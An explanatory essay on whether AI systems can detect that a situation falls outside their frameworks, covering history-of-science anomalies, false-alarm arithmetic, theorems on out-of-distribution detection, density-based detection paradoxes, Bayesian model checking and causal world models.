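# Can AI systems tell when a situation falls outside established frameworks?

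## What it means to notice that a framework has failed

A framework is the set of categories, rules and assumptions that a person or machine uses to interpret a situation. Examples include a doctor's list of possible diagnoses, Newton's laws combined with a list of the planets, and the information about roads in a driverless car's software. People rely on frameworks because they usually fit, but sometimes one stops fitting, and the person or machine using it may not notice. Research on whether artificial intelligence (AI) can notice draws on statistics, machine learning, psychology and the history of science. Two cases from the history of science show the difficulty.

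In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found Uranus straying from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. They kept the theory and questioned the background assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each calculated where an eighth would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Mercury was also straying, with the point of its orbit nearest the sun moving forward slightly faster than the theory allowed. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun, but no such planet exists. The discrepancy remained unexplained until Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, replaced Newton's account of gravity.

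Both were anomalies, observations that conflict with what a framework predicts, and the observations alone did not show that one came from a missing planet and the other from a faulty theory. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he argued that no hypothesis yields a prediction by itself. A prediction about Uranus depends on the law of gravity, a list of planets, beliefs about how telescopes work, and a lot of mathematics. When it fails, the physicist learns that something in the group is false, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". The error can even be in the mathematics. For sixty years Newton's theory seemed to give only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth, and a few people proposed changing the inverse-square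 law. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962), in *The Response to Crisis*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, recounts how Alexis Clairaut showed in 1750 that the law could stand and the calculation was wrong. Duhem hoped that scientists' "good sense" would tell them which belief to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is doubtful, understandably, since proposing an unseen planet was sensible in both cases but led astronomers to Neptune in one and to Vulcan, which does not exist, in the other.

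### Flagging, diagnosis and revision

"Noticing that the framework has failed" covers at least three separate steps: flagging that something is unusual, diagnosing which assumption is wrong, and revising the framework, or at least changing what one does. Astronomers flagged the anomalies in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury equally well, but they diagnosed Uranus correctly and misdiagnosed Mercury for half a century. Revision was easy for Uranus, because adding a planet left the theory unchanged, but Mercury required a new theory. Creating one takes abduction, the invention of a new hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. The AI researcher Tom Zahavy has based an argument about the limits of language models on abduction.

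The gap between flagging and diagnosis can be wide even when no major theory is at stake. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, another chapter of the same book, Kuhn describes discovery as recognising "both that something is and what it is". In November 1895 the physicist Wilhelm Roentgen saw a screen glow when, given what he knew about his shielded apparatus, it should have stayed dark. He needed seven weeks of experiments to establish that a new kind of radiation caused the glow. At least one other investigator had seen the same glow earlier without discovering anything.

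Kuhn's vocabulary has become standard for this subject. A paradigm is a framework that a whole scientific field shares. Under a paradigm, researchers do what he calls normal science. They solve puzzles whose solution the paradigm seems to guarantee, and if a puzzle resists, colleagues blame the researcher rather than the theory. An anomaly is a violation of the expectations that the paradigm creates. Most anomalies remain puzzles, but a few, for reasons that Kuhn thought no general rule could capture, grow into a crisis, in which competing fixes multiply, the rules of research loosen, and specialists no longer quite agree on what the paradigm is. Even then, scientists abandon the paradigm only when they have another to adopt. An anomaly can also be correctly flagged and publicly known without leading to a crisis, as happened with Mercury. Astronomers knew of the discrepancy for decades, but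 nobody seriously doubted Newton because of it. Relativity grew out of problems elsewhere in physics and also resolved the discrepancy.

Kuhn points out that some discrepancy always exists between a theory and the facts, and that a scientist who stops to examine each one will get little done. Scientists who leave discrepancies unexamined are therefore not doing so out of stubbornness.

### Why most alarms are false

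Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose that 1 case in 1,000 is novel, meaning that the framework does not fit it, and that a detector catches 90% of novel cases but wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. Over 100,000 cases, it produces the following:

| | Novel | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

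Of the 5,085 alarms, 90 are real, or 1.8%. Fewer than 2 alarms in 100 point to anything new. The other 4,995 are false alarms (ordinary cases flagged as novel), and the 10 novel cases that slipped through are misses. In the form of Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged case is novel equals

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018.

The detector performs poorly because the prior, 0.001, is so low. A prior is how strongly one believes something before seeing the new evidence. If 1 case in 10 were novel, two out of three of the same detector's alarms would be right. When only 1 in 1,000 is novel, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for even half of its alarms to be right.

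The claim that a system "detects 90% of novel inputs" is close to meaningless without its false-alarm rate and how common novel inputs are where people will use it. An expert, human or machine, who dismisses most anomalies may be acting reasonably, but will also dismiss anomalies like the one in Mercury's orbit, which Newtonian gravity could not explain.

### Three ways to fall outside a framework

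Some framework failures are easier to detect than others. In *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, Wray, Jones and Laird (2025) point out that developers have finite time and money but the possible situations are endless. Developers must therefore make assumptions, such as that a car sold in North America will only ever drive on the right. Together these assumptions form the system's "design scope". Wray et al. sort the situations outside that scope by what the system is missing.

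Sometimes the features are all familiar and only the combination is new. Their example is a driving system that learned on roads with speed limits under 100 mph and now has to go much faster. The system represents speed perfectly well. It simply has no experience at that value, and so no action it can recommend with confidence. They call this case "out of distribution". (The term usually has a wider meaning, which is the more useful one: an input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the data a system learned from, in a way that matters for its task. The last clause is essential, because almost every real input is new in some way that makes no difference.)

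In other cases the relevant information reaches the sensors but the system has no category for it. A camera-based lane-follower encountering snow for the first time receives images of it, but none of the system's features represent snow or its effect on lane markings. The chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier were once in a similar position. According to Kuhn, both tested the gas we call oxygen by mixing it with nitric oxide in the standard proportions, got a result close to that for ordinary air, and identified it on that basis. The procedure did not allow for a gas that behaved like oxygen. When Priestley later tried other proportions, the difference from ordinary air was obvious.

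The worst case is when the decisive fact never reaches the system. Wray and colleagues imagine a vehicle near an active volcano whose sensors cannot distinguish lava from rock. It will plan a route around lava exactly as it would around rocks. No analysis of the sensor data can reveal the problem, because the data are the same in both situations. The system would need another sensor, or information from elsewhere suggesting that its current sensors are inadequate.

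Most research on responding to the unfamiliar, at least in reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn by trial and reward, has dealt with new combinations of familiar features. This affects how much we can conclude from good results. A system can flag a speed of 140 mph just by comparing it with past speeds, but it needs more than such a comparison to recognise that snow has changed what the lane markings can be relied on for. Whether AI can do this is the main point in dispute.

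### Familiarity and structure

The comparison with past speeds is an example of a familiarity signal, which measures how closely an input resembles past data but doesn't explain why it differs. Structural understanding is a usable model of what depends on what, which makes it possible to work out what would happen if a part changed. Researchers often discuss it in terms of world models, a system's internal representations of how its environment behaves, but world models vary a great deal in how much structure they contain. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) illustrates this range with a series of solar system examples borrowed from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas. The least structured is a table of memorised answers. A map of the solar system can show which planet lies closest to the sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show where they will be next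 month. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the earth's orbit would change if the sun were 5% heavier.

An orrery would have been enough to show that Uranus was off its predicted path, but Adams and Le Verrier needed the simulator to work out which unseen body would produce the deviation. This is a good argument that diagnosis requires a model of what depends on what. But Le Verrier had the same simulator when he turned to Mercury, and it led him to propose Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. Such a model helps locate a fault in the details, such as a missing planet, but it can mislead when the model itself is wrong.

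### Three accounts of what the ability requires

According to one account, recognising that a framework has failed requires structural understanding, which current AI lacks. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has argued along these lines for years. *AI's challenge of understanding the world* (Mitchell, 2023) says that people reason in unfamiliar situations using models that reflect the causes of events and not just their correlations, and that AI systems seem to have nothing so rich. In 2024 Mitchell told a scientific meeting that doing the right thing in a new situation is the core of what understanding means. Science News reported the remark in *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, which also described a test by Mitchell and Martha Lewis. When they shuffled the alphabet, people could still continue a letter sequence, but the GPT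 models of the day got markedly worse. Those models are long out of date, so the result is only of historical interest, but the argument behind it does not depend on them.

A system can perform well while relying on the wrong kind of knowledge. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) describes OthelloGPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from 20 million game records, without being given a board. Researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity with up to 99.5% accuracy, which looks very much like a world model. Closer study by another group suggested that the network instead used many local rules, each covering a few squares and some contradicting others, which together nearly always gave the right answer. Such a "bag of heuristics" passes ordinary tests but should fail when the situation is new enough,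 such as on a larger board. Until then, it is hard to distinguish from a real world model.

In a 2026 version of the argument, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) calls the missing ability "strong generalisation". People first recognise that a situation does not fit the standard concepts. They then work out which concepts do apply, or whether they need a new one, and finally weigh those concepts and reach a verdict. Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, are good at the weighing but, in the researcher's view, poor at the first two steps. On this account, people do those steps half-instinctively, so they don't notice when a machine that talks well does them badly. The psychologist Gary Klein's work on expertise supports the idea that these steps run below deliberate thought.

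The same researcher tried the idea out on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The prompt adapts an old joke about Plato, who supposedly defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes, who replied by holding up a plucked chicken. In the prompt, a scientist defines human beings by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. One listener grabs a "fellow" by the neck and argues that he is no real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another objects that the fellow fits the scientist's definition, and the prompt asks who is right. Claude sided with the objector, mentioned Plato and Diogenes, and advised the first listener to find a plucked bird, but it did not raise the possibility that the "fellow" was one.

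The example is neat but weak evidence. It is a single prompt with no human comparison, and the word "fellow" leads any reader to think of a person. Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, but someone reading the prompt has only a few dozen words to go on, and plenty of people would presumably have answered as Claude did. The example's proponent also holds that models pass benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) by finding the simplest pattern that works, so that success on a benchmark is no sign of strong generalisation. If every success is explained away as a narrow fix and every failure is taken to show what the model is really like, it is hard to see what result could count against this view, so its defenders need to name one in advance.

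A second account attributes the problem to incentives and measurement. On this view, a system needs calibrated uncertainty, meaning that about three in four of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right, and training that rewards it for acting on that uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that models state falsehoods confidently because most tests reward guessing. Abstaining (declining to answer or saying that the question cannot be answered) scores zero, while a guess might earn points. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from a test of factual questions, where counting only correct answers ranks the older model o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and almost never abstained, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and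 26% wrong and abstained on the remaining 52%.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule alongside the question. If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and an error loses *L* points, guessing is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of three points, that threshold is 75%. Training can use the same approach. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly shifts the balance between accuracy and false answers.

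This account is attractive because it claims that knowing one's limits is easier than knowing the answers. OpenAI's example is a small model that knows no Māori and can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little has to judge how far to trust itself. This is a fair point about missing knowledge, but "a language I do not know" is already a category in the small model's framework, just as an unknown birthday is an ordinary kind of gap. Kalai and colleagues are writing about factual errors of this sort and do not claim to have solved how to recognize failed frameworks. Anyone who extends their argument that far has to explain why the confidence figure should stay accurate when the framework that produces it is at fault. Le Verrier had good reason to be confident in Vulcan, a planet that does not exist, because the same method had already led him to Neptune.

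*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, including Mitchell, 2026) traces AI's trouble with novel environments to weak metacognition, the monitoring and management of one's own reasoning. The paper notes that training usually rewards a model's output, which may be right for the wrong reasons, and suggests rewarding a model only when both its strategy and its answer are correct. It leaves open whether that would work or whether training can never be enough with current designs, just as no amount of exposure to language will get a squirrel to talk.

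Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) question the standard on which the other two accounts rely. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. In their view, evolution fitted people for a narrow range of tasks, and people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess by human standards but poor compared with a program that is not hard to write. If they are right, people and machines have no general ability to notice that a framework has failed, only narrower abilities that work where evolution or experience has tuned them.

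Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time, memory or data, and that under real constraints people can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. They seem to have the stronger argument about resources. But their examples concern how well people perform, and performing badly is different from failing to notice it. People know that they lose to chess programs and cannot echolocate like bats. They learned this from instruments, rivals and other species, which suggests that someone can discover a blind spot through outside evidence without ever perceiving it directly. Goldfeder and colleagues' account doesn't support the calibration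 camp either. They recommend building world models, because quick adaptation needs strong assumptions about how the world works.

To distinguish between these accounts, researchers need situations that a system's training cannot have covered. They can simulate a world with different physical laws (an altered-law world), or train a language model only on text written before a chosen date (a past-only model), so that every later discovery is new to it. If structural understanding is the bottleneck, a model that has only learned when to abstain should flag trouble in these settings but diagnose it badly. If calibration and training are enough, caution learned on ordinary questions should carry over to questions whose premises no longer hold. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, human experts should also do poorly outside their expertise, so researchers would need a human comparison group to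 show that the weakness is specific to machines.

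## What mathematics shows about detecting the unfamiliar

Some limits on recognising novelty hold for any learner, human or machine, because the learner has plenty of examples of what is ordinary and none of what is new.

### Learning what is new from examples of what is old

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) state the problem formally in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. A learner builds a detector from labelled examples drawn from a known distribution, such as photographs of cats and dogs. Once the detector is in use, a fraction α of its inputs comes from a second, unknown distribution. The detector should classify the cats and dogs correctly and flag everything else. The learner has no examples from the second distribution to train on and does not know α.

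For a detector *h*, let R_in(*h*) be its average error on known inputs and R_out(*h*) its average error on novel ones. In the simplest case these are its false-alarm rate and its miss rate. Its overall error is

R_α(*h*) = (1 − α) R_in(*h*) + α R_out(*h*).

Fang and colleagues call detection learnable, for some collection of possible situations, if a single learning procedure gets as close as one likes to the lowest achievable error in every one of them, given enough examples. They prove that this requires, for every α from 0 up to (but not including) 1,

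min R_α(*h*) = (1 − α) min R_in(*h*) + α min R_out(*h*),

where each minimum is over all the detectors available (strictly, it is an infimum). In words, one detector must be able to do both jobs as well as two specialists could do them separately. The reason is that the learner sees the same examples whatever α is, so it has to produce the same detector whether novel inputs are rare or common. That detector must be close to the best possible when only false alarms matter, and also when almost only misses do.

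This condition fails when the two distributions overlap. Suppose that known inputs are numbers scattered evenly between 0 and 2, and novel inputs are numbers scattered evenly between 1 and 3. A detector that accepts everything raises no false alarms, and one that flags everything misses no novel inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But a single detector has to either accept or flag each number between 1 and 2, and these numbers make up half of each group. If half of all inputs are novel, it will get at least a quarter of all inputs wrong, so the left-hand side is 0.25. More examples don't help, because 1.5 is the same number whichever distribution it came from. Wray and colleagues' vehicle has this problem because its sensors cannot distinguish lava from rock. The best detector accepts the middle numbers if novel inputs are rare (low α) and flags them if novel inputs are common (high α),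 but the training examples contain no information about α.

The first impossibility theorem concerns the set *H* of available detectors. Let φ∘*H* be the same set with the class labels removed, so that each detector only sorts inputs into "known" and "novel". If |φ∘*H*| > 1, meaning that the set offers at least two ways of sorting, then detection is not learnable over the collection of all possible situations. This condition holds for any set that contains a useful detector.

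Fang and colleagues also prove that assuming known and novel inputs never overlap is often not enough to make detection learnable. Their second theorem covers sets of detectors with a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. In ordinary supervised learning, where the learner sees examples of every class, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees success. That guarantee fails for novelty detection if, for any given input, some detector in the set could flag it, and there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept.

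Detection becomes learnable again when the possible situations are restricted further. If known and novel inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable for neural-network detectors exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are 256^3,072 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and a guarantee that holds only as the number of examples grows is of little use at that scale. A more practical restriction is a minimum distance between known and novel inputs. It fits cases such as telling photographs of objects from handwritten digits, which differ in both content and style. When the novel inputs are other kinds of object photographed in the same style, the distributions may overlap, and Fang and colleagues leave open when detection is feasible. They conclude that nobody should expect a detection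 algorithm to work universally.

### How many examples are enough

This is bleaker than experience suggests, since practical detectors often work. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) attribute part of the gap to how learnability is defined. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, in which a number of examples fixed in advance is enough to reach a given accuracy in every situation in the collection. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider non-uniform learnability, in which the learner must still reach that accuracy and stop, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the situation, so nobody can state it in advance.

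Suppose that every novel input lies more than a distance τ from every known one. The learner can then accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and as examples accumulate, the accepted region grows to cover nearly all the known ones. No fixed number of examples is enough for every situation, because the known inputs could form any number of scattered clusters. If they all fit inside a region of known size, a fixed number is enough. Garov and Chaudhuri work through several assumptions of this kind:

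| Assumption | Learnable eventually? | Learnable with a fixed number of examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Known and novel inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| They are more than τ apart | Yes | Only with a further limit, such as a known size for the known region |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities varies smoothly | Yes | Only with a further limit, such as a known size for the known region |
| No overlap, and the known region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
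| The same, and the known inputs have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

A convex region contains the line segment between any two of its points, so a learner that assumes convexity can safely accept everything between its examples. This approach fails if nearly all the known inputs lie exactly on the edge of a disc, because the polygon formed by any finite number of examples on a circle contains no other point of that circle. Requiring the inputs' probability distribution to have a density rules out this case.

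The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would be enough if the set contained a perfect detector. The counterexample uses detectors that accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. However many ordinary numbers the learner sees, infinitely many others could still be the exception. Garov and Chaudhuri show that without further assumptions, no learning rule can guarantee an error below α(1 − α), where α is the share of inputs that are novel. If 10% of inputs are novel, this limit is 9%, while a detector that accepts everything has an error of 10%.

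So several cases become learnable in the non-uniform sense, but only for a learner with the right assumptions. For example, the learner has to know the distance τ in advance, and τ depends partly on novel inputs, which the learner has never seen.

### Why low probability is not novelty

Many detectors estimate how probable each input is and flag the improbable ones. For continuous measurements, they estimate density, or probability per unit of volume, which can be very misleading about whether an input is unfamiliar.

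For 1,000 independent measurements, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, density is highest at the origin, where every measurement is exactly 0. But the squared distance of a sample from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so samples lie about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 units away, nearly all of them between 29 and 34. The density at the origin is e^500 (roughly 10^217) times the density at a typical sample, but the region around the origin has so little volume that nobody will ever draw a sample from it. A density detector would therefore rank a patient who was exactly average on 1,000 unrelated medical measurements as the most ordinary possible, even though such a patient would be extremely rare.

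Something similar happens with images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then showed it photographs of house numbers. The model gave the house numbers the higher density. They averaged 2.389 bits per dimension, against 3.464 for new photographs of animals and vehicles, and fewer bits means higher density. An image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of model made the same error, but a model trained on house numbers did not give animals and vehicles the higher density. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the variance of the data. House-number images vary less, which puts them nearer the middle of the distribution, rather like the origin in the example above.

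Those models are now old, but the puzzle remains. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five families of correction that researchers have proposed since, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) offers another. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), some researchers attribute the problem to the difference between regions of high density and regions that hold most of the probability, while others attribute it to errors in the models' estimates. The problem may also depend on the kind of data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) assumes that it seldom occurs with ordinary tables of data.

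One popular correction is the typicality test, which accepts an input only if its log-density is close to the average for known data. The test correctly flags the origin, but it accepts a point whose first measurement is 31.6 and whose other 999 are all 0. That point has a typical density because it lies at the usual distance from the origin, even though a standard normal distribution will practically never produce a measurement of 31.6.

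Better estimates would not remove the difficulty, according to Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They assume a model that knows the true density exactly, and show that its ranking of inputs still depends on how someone chose to record the data. Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides spread evenly between 10 and 20 centimetres. Recorded by side length, all the tiles have the same density. Recorded by area, the smallest have twice the density of the largest, though the tiles themselves are unchanged. In general, if an invertible function *f* converts one way of recording the data into another, then

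p_new(*f*(*x*)) = p_old(*x*) / |det *J*(*x*)|,

where the determinant of *J*, the matrix of derivatives of *f*, measures how much *f* stretches space around *x*. Stretching lowers density and squeezing raises it. Le Lan and Dinh prove that by stretching and squeezing in the right places one can give the points almost any densities at all, and so any ranking. They also prove that one can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was, which defeats the typicality test too.

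These constructions are a worst case, since cameras aren't designed to fool anomaly detectors. Le Lan and Dinh therefore add an example in ordinary pixel values, with a few white pixels among thousands of black ones. Any viewer would pick out the white pixels, but their values fall in such a narrow range that their density equals that of the black ones. A detector using the exact density flags only a shade of grey barely lighter than black.

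They recommend instead using the ratio of an input's density under the known distribution to its density under a background distribution. This ratio stays the same however the data are recorded. But someone has to specify the background distribution, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like, so the learner again needs an assumption about things it hasn't seen.

### Why updating cannot reveal that every hypothesis is false

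A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a prior probability, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. The agent has no way to discover that all its hypotheses are wrong, even though this method is often considered the ideal of rational learning.

Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that its tosses are independent with a 0.5 chance of heads or independent with a 0.8 chance, and initially thinks them equally likely. The coin actually alternates between heads and tails. Each pair of tosses has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the first hypothesis and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on the second, so every pair multiplies the odds in favour of 0.5 by about 1.56. After 10 tosses the agent is 90% sure that the chance of heads is 0.5, and after 100 the odds are about 4.9 billion to one. It will confidently give the next toss a 0.5 chance of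 heads, even though anyone who looked at the sequence could predict the result.

The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly. Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the general result. After *n* observations, the probability of a hypothesis θ is roughly proportional to

prior(θ) × exp(−*n* (*d*(θ) − *d**)),

where *d*(θ) measures how far the hypothesis's predictions are from the truth per observation, and *d** is the smallest such distance among the hypotheses considered. For the alternating coin, *d* is about 0.69 for the 0.5 hypothesis and 0.92 for the 0.8 hypothesis. Only the difference of 0.22 affects the agent's beliefs. The 0.69, which measures how bad the better hypothesis is, cancels out. The agent therefore converges on the least wrong hypothesis available and grows just as confident as it would if that hypothesis were true.

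An obvious repair is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". Bayes' rule then requires a probability for the observed tosses if none of the other hypotheses is true. Spreading the probability evenly over all possible sequences gives every sequence of 100 tosses a probability of 0.5^100, the same as a fair coin does, so the catch-all would never gain on the fair coin. It can gain only if it gives more probability to sequences with some kind of pattern, and someone has to decide which patterns. Gelman and Shalizi add that a catch-all generally makes a substantial difference to the agent's other conclusions, even when someone can calculate its likelihood.

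### Choosing what to check

Statisticians address this problem with checks that go beyond Bayes' rule. In 1980 George Box argued that statisticians should alternate between fitting a model and criticising it. They should criticise it by comparing the data with the model's predictions, because the updated probabilities alone cannot reveal a poor fit. Gelman and Shalizi develop this into a general account of good practice. The statistician fits the model, uses it to simulate many new datasets, and computes the same summary for the real data and each simulated dataset. The statistician then checks whether the real value looks out of place among the simulated ones.

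For the coin, a good summary is the number of switches between heads and tails. In 100 independent tosses of a fair coin there are 99 chances to switch, each with probability 0.5, so the expected number of switches is 49.5, with a standard deviation of about 5. The real sequence has 99, about ten standard deviations too many, which is enough to rule out the model without proposing a better one.

The result depends on the choice of summary, though. The alternating sequence has 50 heads, exactly the number expected from a fair coin. The probability of the whole sequence doesn't help either. A fair coin makes every sequence equally probable, so the alternating sequence would also pass a typicality test perfectly. To find anything wrong, someone has to think of checking the order of the tosses.

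Covington and Miller (2025) show the same thing in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, using a simulated coin that tends to repeat its last result instead of alternating. Each of 100 tosses copied the one before with probability 0.8 and was otherwise a fresh fair toss. They fitted a model of independent tosses and ran three checks. The checks on the estimated chance of heads (p = 0.58) and the overall mix of heads and tails (p = 0.74) found nothing unusual, but the check for dependence between neighbouring tosses gave p = 0.0000046.

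Covington and Miller point out that an analyst could check infinitely many summaries, and needs some idea of what might be wrong to choose among them. They cite a textbook example that recommends checking the smallest value in Simon Newcomb's 1882 measurements of the speed of light. The check works because two of the 66 measurements are far too low, which somebody had apparently noticed before choosing it. Covington and Miller's method supplies default checks for any model, covering extreme values, distributions of the wrong shape, dependence between parts of the data, and dependence on outside variables. This is real progress because the analyst no longer needs a specific suspicion about each model. But the defaults still reflect general suspicions, and can miss problems that fall outside them. For example, a coin whose tosses tended to copy the toss seven places earlier would probably pass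 a check for dependence between neighbouring tosses.

An analyst who tries enough summaries of the data will always find something alarming, because every sequence of 100 tosses is peculiar in some respect. Every model in social science is also at least slightly false, so with enough data it will fail some check. Gelman and Shalizi therefore want checks aimed at errors that would undermine the particular conclusions one cares about. In their example, a model of American voting assumed that income had the same effect on votes in every state. Graphs of each state's data showed that the model did not fit, and a revised model revealed a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Looking state by state was a natural check for a political scientist, and it exposed the error because the effect of income did vary by state.

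Statisticians disagree about whether this counts as leaving Bayesian reasoning behind. Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, accepts that updating only shows which of the available values are "less bad", but argues that the check itself can be Bayesian. The source of the suspicion matters more than the label, and neither side has a formula for it. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) also acknowledges that no general rule determines when a failed check means that the model has to change.

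### What the right assumptions can do

An agent can still recognise novelty if it gives even a very small probability to the right kind of structure. The coin-watching agent could, for example, give a one-in-a-million probability to the hypothesis that each toss switches from the last with some unknown probability, all values being equally likely beforehand. If the coin strictly alternates, this hypothesis becomes more probable than the fair coin by the 25th toss. The original agent gives the hypothesis no probability, so no amount of data, even a billion tosses, will lead it to the pattern.

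The impossibility theorems therefore have limited scope. They apply to learners that must succeed in every situation in a very broad class, and real environments are much narrower. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data happen to be well behaved. The theorems also assume a learner that passively receives ordinary examples. Fang and colleagues exclude methods that train on sample anomalies, and neither paper covers systems that can run an experiment, ask a question or switch on another sensor.

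The limits in these theorems would also apply to a person who had only the same examples and no other knowledge. People who notice that a framework has failed must be relying on assumptions about how things tend to go wrong, acquired through evolution, education or experience. A language model trained on a large share of what people have written has presumably absorbed many of the same assumptions, and would have little trouble with an alternating coin. It is an empirical question whether those assumptions extend to failures that nobody has written about, and a separate mathematical question whether they must amount to a causal model of the world.

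## Whether coping with change requires knowing how the world works

In familiar conditions, an agent can often act well just by knowing which things usually occur together. Changed conditions seem to demand more. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that copes well with a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

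An agent here is anything that makes decisions in pursuit of a goal. A causal model consists of a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, it gives the results of interventions, which are changes that something outside the system imposes on a variable. A local intervention alters a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as setting a thermostat to 20 degrees or adding 3 to whatever it reads. Regret is the average payoff that an agent loses by not acting optimally:

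δ = (expected payoff of the best policy) − (expected payoff of the agent's policy).

### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose a commuter chooses each morning between driving and taking the train, without seeing the road. Driving is worth 10 if the road is clear and 0 if it is icy, and the train is worth 6 either way. The council sometimes salts the road. It does this on cold nights, so records may well show more ice on salted roads. The commuter needs to know the chance of ice, *p*, if the council salts the road regardless of the weather.

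An observer who knows the payoffs can work out *p* by watching a commuter who always chooses optimally. The observer announces a lottery: with probability *q* someone will grit the road, and otherwise someone will deliberately ice it over. Driving is now worth 10*q*(1 − *p*) on average. If the commuter would drive on a gritted road and take the train on an iced one, there must be a value of *q* in between at which the choice switches, and there

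10*q*(1 − *p*) = 6.

If the switch comes at *q* = 0.75, then *p* = 0.2. The observer then repeats this for a road that someone has kept free of grit. Suppose the commuter prefers the train to driving on that road, so the alternative in the lottery has to be a road completely cleared of ice. If *r* is the chance of ice without grit, driving is worth 10(1 − *qr*), and a switch at *q* = 0.5 means that *r* = 0.8. The observer has now learned from the commuter's choices that gritting cuts the chance of ice from 80% to 20%, which could not be learned from the records alone.

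Richens and Everitt apply this method first to the variables that affect the payoff directly, then work back through their causes. The commuter need never have drawn a graph or thought about causes, because the pattern of choices contains the information. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, and weak causal links may be lost. While the regret is small, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient for low regret.

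### What the theorem assumes

The agent's decision must not affect the environment, just as taking the train does not affect the ice, and no single decision can be best in all circumstances. Each variable must have a finite number of values, and the variables must include every common cause, whether or not the agent can see it. Even then, there are a few exceptions in finely balanced cases. For example, choices based on average payoffs cannot reveal a variable that changes how widely payoffs vary but not their average.

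The most demanding assumption is that the agent keeps its regret low under every local intervention on every variable, and under every random mixture of these interventions. No person or machine comes close to this. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have learned part of the model. They also exclude changes that add new variables to the environment, and such changes are among the most likely to break a framework.

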